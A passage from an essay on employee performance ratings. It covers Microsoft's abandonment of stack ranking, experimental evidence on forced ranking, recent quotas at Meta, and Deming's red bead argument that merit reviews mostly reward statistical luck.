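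Microsoft required managers to grade employees against one another from 1 to 5 and to put a small percentage at the bottom. The journalist Kurt Eichenwald wrote in Vanity Fair that every current and former employee he interviewed called this the most destructive process in the company (East Idaho News, *Microsoft Revamps Employee Evaluation*). Their unanimity is striking, although he was writing about Microsoft's decline and may have spoken mostly to people who were unhappy there.

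SHRM's *'Stack Ranking' Ends at Microsoft, Generating Heated Debate* reports that on 12 November 2013 Lisa Brummel, Microsoft's head of human resources, told staff there would be "No more curve". She told GeekWire that managers could now distribute raises and bonuses as they saw fit, within a fixed budget. The fixed budget preserves some of the rivalry between employees. If a manager has $100,000 for ten engineers and gives one $20,000, the other nine share $80,000. But the manager no longer has to rate anyone a failure, and can give all ten the same amount if they did equally well.

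Microsoft did very well in the following decade, but it is hard to tell how much dropping forced ranking contributed. Satya Nadella became chief executive less than three months after the announcement, and the company's cloud business grew enormously. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Microsoft teams before and after the change.

In a laboratory experiment published in 2013, the economists Johannes Berger, Christine Harbring and Dirk Sliwka had people do simple tasks for a bonus that depended on a supervisor's rating. Workers produced about 6 to 12% more under forced ranking, where supervisors had to give different grades, than when supervisors could be as generous as they liked. But forced ranking did harm when workers could easily sabotage each other. This suggests that forced ranking suits people who work alone better than engineers who share a codebase, who can easily sabotage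 a colleague by refusing to answer a question.

Large technology companies have become stricter again, though most have not gone as far as Microsoft's old rule. After its cuts in early 2025, Meta told managers to put 15 to 20% of employees in the lowest group of ratings at mid-year, up from 12 to 15% the year before, according to Business Insider. It applied these shares to groups of at least 150 people, which avoids the worst of the small-team problem. Under its 2026 system, only about 10% are expected to get one of the two lowest ratings. In 2025, Microsoft began offering poor performers a choice between an improvement plan and money to leave, but it did not bring back a fixed share of low ratings.

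An expected share, such as GitLab's, can work much like a compulsory one, because many managers will find it easier to mark somebody down than to justify an exception. Employees can't easily tell how firm the expectation is, so they have some reason to compete with their colleagues even if the company would allow an exception.

### Should companies abolish merit ratings?

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War, wanted companies to stop rating individuals. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), he listed the annual merit review among the "deadly diseases" of Western management. He thought the review made people fearful, turned colleagues into rivals and rewarded those who did well within the system over those who tried to improve it.

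Deming's main argument was statistical. In a demonstration at his seminars, volunteers dipped a paddle with 50 holes into a box of beads, a fifth of which were red and stood for defects. Deming played the manager, praising volunteers who drew few red beads and scolding or dismissing those who drew many, although none of them could affect how many they drew.

The average draw contains 10 red beads, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 2.8. The best and worst of six equally able workers will typically differ by about seven beads, so one might have 6 defects and another 13. A manager who saw only these figures would think the second worker was twice as careless. Deming guessed from his own experience that 94% of problems at work came from the system, which only management could change, but the demonstration does not depend on that number.

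In Benson and colleagues' data, a salesperson at the 75th percentile sold about 11 times as much as one at the 25th percentile in the same firm and month. Hardly anyone is 11 times as good at selling as a colleague, so much of the gap must come from the territories, products and customers that the firm assigned to them.

Without merit ratings, Ruth could repair the checkout without losing anything, and nobody would need to build a panel to impress people at a calibration meeting. The usual objection is that the company would then not reward differences in contribution. A company that pays everyone alike may lose its best people to one that doesn't, as Safelite's experience suggests. It would also get less out of somebody like Ana, who works on whatever earns her a bonus. And employees would still have a reason to impress whoever decided promotions, unless the company promoted by seniority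 and accepted some less able managers.

Deming accepted that some people are much better or worse than others. He wanted companies to single out only those whose results were too extreme to be chance, and to give everyone else raises by a common formula, presumably based on seniority. In his red bead experiment, the usual limits of three standard deviations would put everyone who drew between 2 and 18 red beads in the same group.

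This protects people from being punished for bad luck, but over a short period it also hides real ability. Suppose a worker could keep her average down to 6 red beads, 40% fewer than her colleagues. In any single draw, she would still almost certainly fall within the limits and get the ordinary raise. Over 25 draws, luck would largely even out. The limits for the average would narrow to between 8.3 and 11.7, and hers would fall well below them.

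A company that rates people every six months is therefore more likely to reward luck than one that waits several years, though a good engineer may leave before the record is long enough to judge. Engineers also don't repeat the same task 25 times under the same conditions. Their managers have to compare a checkout repair with a recommendation panel, and they can't determine which was worth more by averaging.
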